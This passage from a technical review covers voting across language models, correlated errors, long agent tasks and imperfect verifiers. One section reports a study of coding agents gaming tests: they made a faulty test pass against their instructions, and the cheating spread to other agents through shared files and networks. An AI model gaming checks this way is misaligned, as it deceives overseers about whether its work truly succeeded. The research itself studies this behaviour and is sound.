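Liu attributes this difference to models making different errors in mathematics but the same errors in science. In one count, the four models all gave the same wrong answer to none of 530 mathematics problems and 6 of 198 GPQA questions. The contrast is weaker than it looks from these counts. Another of Liu's tables gives a rate of 0.4% for MATH-500, about 2 of the 500 problems, which conflicts with the count of zero. The same table gives 4.0% for a set of olympiad mathematics problems, higher than the 3.0% for GPQA.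 Also, 2 of the 6 GPQA cases were correct answers that the marking program had rejected.

The remaining four cases show how models can share a mistake. In one, all four models gave the energy needed to form a chemical compound per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram. In another, all four made the same mistaken assumption when counting a particle's turns in an accelerator and got 2,500 instead of 3,536. Independent arithmetic errors would be very unlikely to produce the same number four times.

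### Why the studies reach different conclusions

A wrong answer wins a vote only if enough models give that same answer. Suppose five models answer an open-ended question, and two answer correctly while the other three each make a different mistake. The correct answer wins with two votes, even though most of the models are wrong. If the question had only two possible answers, the three wrong models would have given the same answer and won the vote.

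In the simplest version of Liu's model of shared errors, the chance that all *m* models give the most popular wrong answer is *w* × *s*^*m*, where *w* is the chance that all of them are wrong and *s* is the chance that a model gives that answer when it is wrong. With four models and a *w* of 5%, this happens on 3.3% of questions if *s* is 0.9 and on 0.3% if *s* is 0.5. Two panels with the same ceiling can therefore differ greatly in how often their models all agree on a wrong answer.

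Multiple-choice questions offer few wrong answers, so models that answer incorrectly agree more often. On MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question, Liu's four models all chose the same wrong option 14.3% of the time. But models can also guess the right option by luck, which makes *w* look small. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss only about one question in three million.

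Chen tested the effect of format by asking 79 GPQA questions with and without the multiple-choice options. With the options, there was practically no question that every model missed. Without them, all the models missed the same 10 questions (12.7%), and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. A panel of five language models marked the free answers, and Kohli's results show that such a panel can share errors too. Even so, a near-zero *w* on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how often the models will all fail when they have to write their own answers.

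Models could also agree because they prefer the same answer letters, regardless of the question. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, checked for this in 24 models by rotating the answer options. Letter preference was the largest common pattern after overall skill, but it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and explained little for the others.

The studies also compare panels with different baselines, and the same panel can look like a clear success against its average member and a failure against its best. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, which was 4.5 points better than its average member but almost no better than its best. In the Colombian study, the average model scored about 75%. The vote scored nearly 10 points higher than that and beat 11 of the 15 models, but it scored 6 points lower than the best one.

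The fair comparison depends on what the user knows. A user with a few hundred marked questions from the task can find the best model and use it alone. Without those questions, the user may pick a poor model, and voting protects against that. Liu also makes this argument, but concedes that voting doesn't beat the strongest model when the panel is very unequal.

### Models from different families

Combining models from different developers, the usual advice for making errors more independent, does lower the correlation between their errors, but often only slightly. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied 15 models from five families. Its figures appear below with those from three studies already discussed.

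| Comparison | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Liu, mathematics and science | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Drawing several answers from one model gives much higher correlations than using different models: 0.68 in Liu's experiment and 0.80 in one of Chen's. Replacing repeated samples with any second model therefore makes a bigger difference than which developer that model comes from. In Kohli's panel, the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair. The best judges from each of the seven families together gave 1.9 effective votes, whereas an average set of seven judges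 would have given 2.1.

Models' accuracy may affect how often they make the same mistakes as much as sharing a developer does. Kim and colleagues estimated that on Helm, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed when both were wrong by about 2 percentage points. The rate rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On HuggingFace, the increases were about 7 points for a shared developer and 5 for higher accuracy. In the Colombian study, models grouped by ability more than by developer. Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of the link with accuracy, because when the key is wrong, two excellent models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

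### Why lower correlation may not mean fewer shared errors

Gorbett and colleagues asked how often two models would both accept the same false claim. Their main comparison used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true, rather than the models' written answers. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% even though the correlation fell.

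The two-component identity from the previous section, which adds a term for the correlation to the independent rate *q*₁*q*₂, explains how this can happen. Suppose two components are each wrong on 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. They are both wrong on 4.0% + 5.8% = 9.8% of the claims. If ρ falls to 0.26, this drops to 8.2%. But if the less correlated partner is wrong on 26% of false claims, its extra errors cancel the gain from diversity and the total returns to 9.8%.

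Two of the five families contained only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could appear only in mixed pairs, which affected the comparison. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the other three families, where accuracy was about equal in both kinds of pair. The correlation was still lower in mixed pairs, but shared errors were only about 1 point lower with the first type of probe and no lower with the second. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so knowing that two models come from different families helps very little in predicting how many errors they share.

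Greater accuracy reduced shared errors more. The same researchers compared the first type of probe with the models' written yes-or-no answers, adjusted so that both accepted the same number of claims. The probes shared errors on 9.1% of false claims, against 13.3% for the written answers. The probes' errors were no less correlated, but they were less frequent, so the rate of shared errors expected from independent errors alone fell from 9.3% to 5.4%.

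### Choosing models by how they behave

If a developer's name is a poor guide to how much models differ, one can measure the differences directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) does this with a file compressor. A compressor saves space by exploiting repeated patterns, so two texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately.

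Let C(*x*) and C(*y*) be the compressed lengths of two responses, and C(*xy*) the compressed length of the two joined together. The distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

If two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 800 bytes together, the distance between them is (800 − 400) / 500 = 0.8. The length of the responses and the characters they use also affect this number, so Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation after shuffling the characters in each response. They kept only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions did not predict, which depends on the order and structure of the text.

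They applied this to 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the same models' answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models that were further apart gave the same wrong answer less often, even after adjusting for accuracy and differences in meaning. The partial correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

The 38 models can form 501,942 different panels of five. Tieman and Markou took the 200 most diverse panels by their measure and compared them with other panels of similar accuracy. Under majority vote, the diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 from the other panels. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. The comparison does not show whether either kind of panel beats the best single model.

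The benefit depended on the voting rule. When at least four of the five models had to agree before the panel answered, the diverse panels more often declined to answer, and were no more reliable when they did. The method's main advantage is that it needs no correct answers and no questions from the task. Its effect is small because, as Tieman and Markou found, there was little diversity among the 38 models to select from, a problem that also limits other panels.

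### Diversity against accuracy

Adding a different but weaker model brings in both new correct answers and new errors. In Chen's tests of all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models, weaker members outvoted stronger ones so often that a majority vote was on average less accurate than the panel's best member, by 2 points on an easier mix of questions and 10 points on a harder set.

When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, however, three different models beat three samples from the best single model by 2.7 points on average. The advantage ranged from 1 to 5 points across the 60 ways Chen split the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

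Kim and colleagues saw a similar trade-off between accuracy and variety in a simulated job market, where employers used language models to rank applicants. The latest models ranked applicants more accurately, but their rankings were also more alike. Employers as a group still hired better applicants when each used one of the latest models than when each chose a model at random from a wider range, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

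Training one model differently from the others may add variety to a mixture without losing accuracy. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), a study of forecasting, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved the score by at most 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding an open model that the researchers had trained further for forecasting improved it by about 2.7 points. In the best mixture, that model received more than half of the weight. It forecast about as well as the leading models, but its predictions differed more from theirs.

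Methods for choosing a team of models work best when they consider both accuracy and how much the models differ. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) reports that the most accurate models tend to behave alike, and that measuring difference as well as accuracy improves team selection. *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble* (2026) compared several ways of choosing the models whose answers a system combines. The best single model scored 66.4%, a method that looked for diversity scored 66.9%, and a method that built the team step by step from models that complemented each other scored 71.1%.

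## Voting within long tasks, and errors that spread through teams of agents

Each vote so far has settled a single question. Agents often work through hundreds of steps that depend on each other, so even a small error rate per step becomes a serious problem. If each step is right with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody corrects mistakes, the chance that all *s* steps are right is *p*^*s*. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error on 37% of attempts, and 1,000 steps on about one attempt in 23,000.

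The same arithmetic makes small improvements in accuracy valuable. An agent has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. The formula may also be too optimistic, because the paper found that models made more mistakes when their context, the text they read before answering, contained their own earlier errors. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason before answering reduced it.

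The formula can also be too pessimistic. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that only a few of the tokens (word fragments) in a long text are real decisions, and that the rest follow easily from what came before. If 50 of 1,000 steps are decisions with 99% accuracy and the others never go wrong, the chance of success is 61%, compared with 0.004% if all 1,000 steps have 99% accuracy. This argument combines other researchers' findings, and nobody has yet measured all of its error rates on one task. The formula can also be too pessimistic because agents can notice and undo mistakes. It fits best where every step matters and mistakes can't be undone.

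### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses a task of this kind, the Towers of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, models that had to write out the whole solution usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks, but beyond that their success rate fell to zero.

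Meyerson and colleagues split the task into single moves and gave each one to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling replies until one answer had *k* more votes than any other, then passed the winning position to the next call.

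The system also discarded suspicious replies before counting votes, meaning those that ran past 750 tokens or broke the required format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. Long replies were rare, so removing them hardly changed the average error rate. The main benefit was that fewer steps began with two wrong votes. With *k* = 3, the system made every move correctly.

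### Why a small lead is enough

For two competing answers, a short argument gives the chance that the right one wins. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer *k* ahead. If the wrong answer received *j* votes, the right one received *j* + *k*, so the sequence has probability *p*^(*j* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*j*. Now swap every vote. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer *k* ahead and has probability *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*j* + *k*). The first probability is (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k* times the second, whatever *j* is. The odds of a right result must therefore also be (*p* / (1 − *p*))^*k*, which gives

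P(step is right) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

For a voter that is right 99% of the time, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead (*k*) | Chance that a step is wrong | Chance that a million steps are all right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

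Going from *k* = 3 to *k* = 4 adds only about one vote per step, raising the average from 3.1 to 4.1. A task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger. Meyerson and colleagues could use *k* = 3 because their model was more accurate than the one in the table. With one error per 1,000 votes, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle.

The savings depend on voting after every move. If each call had to produce 500 moves, a model with 99% accuracy per move would get the whole block right about once in 150 attempts. The system would need hundreds of long replies to get two or three correct ones that matched.

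### When the most common answer is wrong

The calculation assumes that *p* is above one half on every step. Suppose one of the million steps is confusing, and the model gets it right only 40% of the time, with all its wrong votes going to the same answer. The formula gives a 23% chance of passing that step at *k* = 3, 16% at *k* = 4 and 2% at *k* = 10. The task cannot succeed more often than its worst step, so a larger lead makes failure more likely. Large majority votes fail on hard questions in the same way, and *Odds Law* (2026) proves this in a general form.

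The right answer can win a vote even when most replies are wrong, if the wrong replies are split among different answers. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) gives an example in which a model answers correctly 30% of the time, gives no answer 10% of the time and is wrong 60% of the time. If all the wrong replies agree, the right answer wins a 16-vote contest 7.4% of the time. If they are spread evenly over 32 wrong answers, it wins 88.7% of the time.

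One step of the Hanoi run came fairly close to this problem. Most steps needed only three votes, but step 10,241 needed 18. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read a list of disks from the wrong end, took disk 14 for the top of a peg when disk 2 was on top, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Two of these replies chose the same illegal move but wrote the resulting position differently, so the system counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes and helped the right answer. Further samples taken after the decision continued to favour the right move, so the result was not just luck.

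### What the puzzle supplied

The Towers of Hanoi suited this method in nearly every way. Meyerson and colleagues knew how to divide the task, and they put a complete strategy in the prompt. Each step was short, the right answer was usually the most common one, and the system could compare answers exactly. The researchers could measure the model's accuracy in advance because they knew the correct move at every step. The format check also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice.

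No information was lost between calls either, because the position and the last move are all the next call needs. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the choice between one agent and several as a trade-off. A single agent becomes less accurate as its context grows, while a team loses information at each handoff. The puzzle strongly favours splitting the work among agents because its history of moves is very long and its handoffs lose nothing.

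Meyerson and colleagues also tried a version in which agents had to decide how to divide a problem themselves. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. Like the Towers of Hanoi, though, multiplication is a regular task with an exact answer, and a short program can solve it.

Results on less regular tasks are much weaker. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) used a vote to choose each action of an agent that operates websites. On the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, sampling 20 actions instead of one for each vote lowered the success rate from 22.6% to 15.1%, probably because the model described the same action in different words, which split the votes for good actions. On the WebArena-Lite benchmark, going from 10 samples to 20 made almost no difference.

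Voting on the results of whole runs helps little if the runs go wrong in the same way. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, because an early wrong action often led to the same wrong answer each time. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about 40% of the tasks unanswered.

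Repeated samples sometimes barely differ. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) had models predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99% of those people, so extra runs could not correct its errors.

Coding agents have a related weakness. *Failure as a Process* (2026) traced failed command-line tasks back to the error that decided the outcome. In 30.7% of cases, that error was a false premise, such as a wrong assumption about the computer the agent was working on. A vote on the next command is unlikely to catch this kind of error, because every sample starts from the same premise.

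These studies show that the conditions for the Hanoi experiment's method are hard to meet, but not that the method would fail outside puzzles, because none of them used it in full. Agents can complete long, irregular tasks in other ways, especially if the result can be reliably checked at the end. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes how about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under a smooth external force. Putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, took another 17 hours.

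### Errors from an earlier stage

In many systems, agents with different jobs pass work along a chain. Suppose a research agent collects figures for a report, and three analysts each draw a conclusion from them and vote. The research agent is wrong 5% of the time, and a wrong figure makes every analyst wrong. Given correct figures, each analyst is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others.

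With one analyst, the system fails 14.5% of the time. With three, it fails 5% + 95% × 2.8% = 7.7% of the time. Adding more analysts can't bring this below 5%, because they all read the same figures, which are wrong 5% of the time. If three independent research agents also vote on the figures before the analysts see them, the failure rate falls to 3.5%. The Hanoi system votes on every position for the same reason.

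*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent team on six benchmarks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. Every arrangement had the same total token budget. The paper's measure of "error amplification" uses the record of the agents' work to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused.

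| Arrangement | Error amplification | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Separate agents, outputs joined together | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Agents that debate each other | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Coordinator, with some direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Coordinator that checks the agents' work | 4.4 | 53.7% |

Although the separate agents' error amplification was 17.2, they failed on only about 1.2 times as many tasks as the single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success once Kim, Gu and colleagues had accounted for other features of the teams. The separate agents' poor result is not evidence against voting, because they neither communicated nor voted, and the system only joined their outputs together.

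The results behind these averages varied widely with the type of task. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, a team with a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, where each action depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

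Agents that read each other's work can also change how the others behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents, most running the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

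When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of earlier submissions, which labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty file but not the sentence. A shared prompt can therefore cause the same failure in many agents, even if they never see each other's work.

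To isolate the effect of teammates, Vaid planted cheats in the file and changed one thing at a time. With one accepted cheat in the file, 96% of gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when it held none. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 86% cheated when the file held an accepted cheat and 9% when it did not. For gpt-5.6-terra, the two rates were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That may not hold for other Claude models or settings, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

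Interaction between agents can undo the benefit of a vote. Suppose three agents each cheat 7% of the time and work separately. If their decisions are independent, a majority of them cheats 1.4% of the time. Now suppose they work in turn, and each sees the accepted work of those before it. As a rough illustration, assume that the first agent still cheats 7% of the time, and that each later agent cheats 94% of the time after seeing a cheat and 4% of the time after seeing only honest work. A majority then cheats about 10.5% of the time, more often than a single agent working alone. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this, which is one reason to test the whole system.

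Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too. They may have copied it because it showed them how to pass the test, regardless of how it was labeled.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions was a cheat, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

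Warnings from honest teammates helped most if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted in the file. Starting with a fresh agent helped too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the earlier agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had seen an empty file.

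The Hanoi system goes further than this, because each call starts fresh and receives only the winning position, so later agents never see replies that lost the vote. Vaid's agents could still read rejected cheats, and no one has tested whether deleting them from the shared file would stop cheating from spreading.

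## Sampling many answers and checking them with an imperfect verifier

Voting selects the right answer only if that answer is more common than any wrong one. With a verifier, one right answer among a hundred can be enough, provided the verifier accepts it and rejects the other 99. Usually, a model writes *N* answers to the same question, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system submits an accepted answer, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all.

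The verifier may be a test suite, a model trained to score answers, or an ordinary language model prompted to look for mistakes. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system that uses a prompted language model to check olympiad proofs. The model's instructions are to act as a verifier rather than a solver, go through the proof step by step, and report every problem without fixing any.

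### Coverage and selection

To succeed, the system must generate at least one right answer among the *N* and then submit a right one. Coverage is the chance that at least one answer is right. If each answer is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, coverage is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which approaches 100% as *N* grows for any *p* above zero.

Sampling more answers can raise coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, much more than it improves selection. A correct answer that appears once in a thousand attempts adds to coverage but has no effect on a vote. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answer 128 problems from the MATH competition set 10,000 times each. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 answers per problem to 98.4% at 10,000. They also tested three ways to choose an answer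 without the answer key: a majority vote, the top score from a reward model, and a vote weighted by those scores. The largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalyzed the same answers and put the majority vote at about 43%.

Extra attempts helped much more where tests could check the answers. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt and 56% with 250, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. These figures count a bug as fixed if the code passes the tests, but for 11.3% of the bugs, the tests produced inconsistent results on the same code. Brown and colleagues also ran the tests for CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. For 35 of 122 problems, at least one of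 these solutions failed the tests.

A better selector can find many of the right answers that a majority vote misses. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compared selectors on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles whose 32 sampled answers included both right and wrong ones, the only puzzles compared, a majority vote chose a wrong answer 24.7% of the time and a trained selector 3.1%. A few lines of code could check a Countdown answer exactly, so the result is mainly useful as a sign of what might be possible on tasks without such a check.

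### The limit on success

Suppose the system checks answers one at a time and submits the first one the verifier accepts. On each attempt, the verifier accepts a right answer with probability *tp* and a wrong one with probability *f*(1 − *p*). Call the sum of these *s*. The system reaches attempt number *i* only if the verifier rejected everything before it, which has probability (1 − *s*)^(*i* − 1). Adding up *tp*(1 − *s*)^(*i* − 1) over *N* attempts gives

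P(success) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The fraction is the share of accepted answers that are right, and the other factor is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer. More attempts push that chance towards 100% but leave the fraction unchanged, so the chance of success can never exceed tp / (tp + f(1 − p)). Iyengar proves the same formula for a system that collects all *N* answers and picks an accepted one at random. The formula is the same because the order of the answers is unrelated to which are right.

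For a verifier with *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the limit is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) = 69% on a task that the model solves 20% of the time, and 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098) = 16% on a task it solves 2% of the time.

| Attempts | Coverage, *p* = 20% | Success, *p* = 20% | Coverage, *p* = 2% | Success, *p* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 18% | 11% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 69% | 64% | 15% |
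| 200 | over 99.9% | 69% | 98% | 16% |

On the harder task, going from 50 attempts to 200 raises coverage from 64% to 98% but raises success by less than one percentage point. By the fiftieth attempt, the verifier has almost always accepted an answer, usually a wrong one. Reaching 90% success would require a false-accept rate of about 0.2%. The same verifier can therefore be good enough for easy tasks and nearly useless for hard ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

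False rejections do less damage. If *f* is zero, the limit is 100% for any *t* above zero, so rejecting right answers only increases the number of attempts the system needs. Proof checkers come closest to this case.

With a single attempt, however, a verifier can only lower the success rate, from *p* to *tp*. Iyengar found this in data from an agent that fixes software bugs. Submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the bugs, while submitting only those a language model rated above 0.5 fixed 25.1%. The best policy used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one from four attempts on. This comparison treats submitting nothing as no better than submitting a wrong patch. If a wrong patch does harm, filtering a single attempt can be worthwhile.

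Some systems submit the highest-scoring answer instead of any answer above a threshold. As they sample more answers, their success rate approaches the share of right answers among those with the highest scores, which may be better or worse than the share among all accepted answers. Iyengar compared such a score, which combines many weak verifiers, with a pool of language-model judges. On MATH-500, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, while selection by the judges reached about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, less than the 46% to 49% from asking a single judge.

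### Uneven difficulty

The coverage formula applies to one task at a time, and putting an average solve rate into it badly overstates coverage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Iyengar gets 61% using each problem's measured solve rate. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

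A made-up case with the same average shows how this happens. If the model solves half the problems 50% of the time and the other half 4% of the time, ten attempts cover 99.9% of the easier problems but only 34% of the harder ones, or 67% overall. The limit on success also falls. With *t* = 90% and *f* = 10%, using the average solve rate of 27% gives a limit of 77%, but calculating the limit separately for each half gives 90% and 27%, which average 59%.

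Adding a second model helps less than one might expect, because it tends to fail on the same problems as the first. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across 128 MATH problems, and on 38 of them, both models succeed less than 5% of the time. Software agents also share some failures. Iyengar examined the results of 175 systems on the 500 bugs in the benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and found 26 bugs that no system fixed.

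Iyengar's formula also covers mixtures of models. Give every answer a random arrival time *u* between 0 and 1, and submit the accepted answer with the earliest time, which amounts to choosing at random. Any competing answer beats an answer that arrives at time *u* with probability *su*, since it must both arrive earlier and pass the verifier. If model 1 writes *n*₁ answers and model 2 writes *n*₂, a particular answer from model 1 is right and wins with probability

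average over u of tp₁ × (1 − s₁u)^(n₁ − 1) × (1 − s₂u)^n₂

Summing this over all the answers from both models gives the success rate on one task, and averaging over tasks accounts for the difficulty the models share. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B with a perfect verifier, the predicted gain from the best mixture was about 5 points if difficulty was assumed to be independent between the models, and 2.4 points using the formula with correlated difficulty. The actual gain was 1.6 points.

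Iyengar fits the formula to a small set of tasks with known answers, then uses it to decide which models to sample, how many answers to draw and how much to check them. On new tasks, the resulting plans came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. However, the formula predicted coverage slightly less accurately than a simple curve fitted to the first few attempts. It also assumes that answers to the same task are independent, which near-duplicate answers would violate.

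### When a wrong answer costs more than no answer

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had already argued that false acceptances cap what repeated attempts can achieve, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. As the verifier, they used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They then used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide which programs were actually correct. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because their lists contained only whole numbers.

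Their argument implies that if a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's accepted answers are, the weak model cannot catch up, however many attempts it makes. Several of the models they tested could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models produce more false positives, while Iyengar reports that stronger ones do. Both are correct, because they measure different things. Iyengar measured *f*, the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on how many wrong programs a model writes. Suppose a strong model with an *f* of 31% is right 90% of the time, and a weak one with an *f* of 1.5% is right 10% of the time. About 3% of the strong model's accepted programs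 would be wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Because *f* varies so much between models, developers need to measure it again whenever they change the model.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a system should make if attempts are free but accepting a wrong program does damage. They gave each right program a value of 1, each accepted wrong program a penalty, and returning no program a value of 0. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

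They explain this with a model based on the results of Llama 3.1 8B. It solves 58% of tasks easily, with an 87% chance per attempt, and has a 13% chance on the other 42%. The verifier accepts every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results, as shares of all tasks:

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Right program accepted | Wrong program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
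| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% |

By the third attempt, the easy tasks are mostly finished and hard ones make up 97% of those still open, so the verifier accepts more wrong programs than right ones, even though the model is no worse at any given task than it was on the first attempt. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. It should stop after one if the harm is twice the benefit, and it should not try at all if the harm is more than about five times the benefit.

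The number of attempts a task needed is therefore a warning sign in its own right. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, and accepts one in *N* of the answers to some task. Then 1/*N* = *p* + *f*(1 − *p*), and solving for *p* shows that the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones is

f(N − 1) / (1 − f)

If a verifier accepts 1% of wrong answers, 9% of the answers it accepts are wrong when it accepts one in ten overall, and about half are wrong when it accepts one in fifty. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which studies this effect in data for training mathematical models, human experts re-graded accepted answers. The share they judged wrong rose with the number of attempts the problem had needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated how many were wrong.

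### Which tasks should get the extra attempts

A system with many tasks and a limited budget also has to decide how to divide its attempts among them. After *k* attempts on a task with solve rate *p*, another attempt adds *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* to the coverage, because it helps only if it is right and all the earlier ones were wrong. This gain is largest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). A sixteenth attempt adds almost nothing on a task with a 50% solve rate, 2.4 points at 6%, and only 0.1 points at 0.1%.

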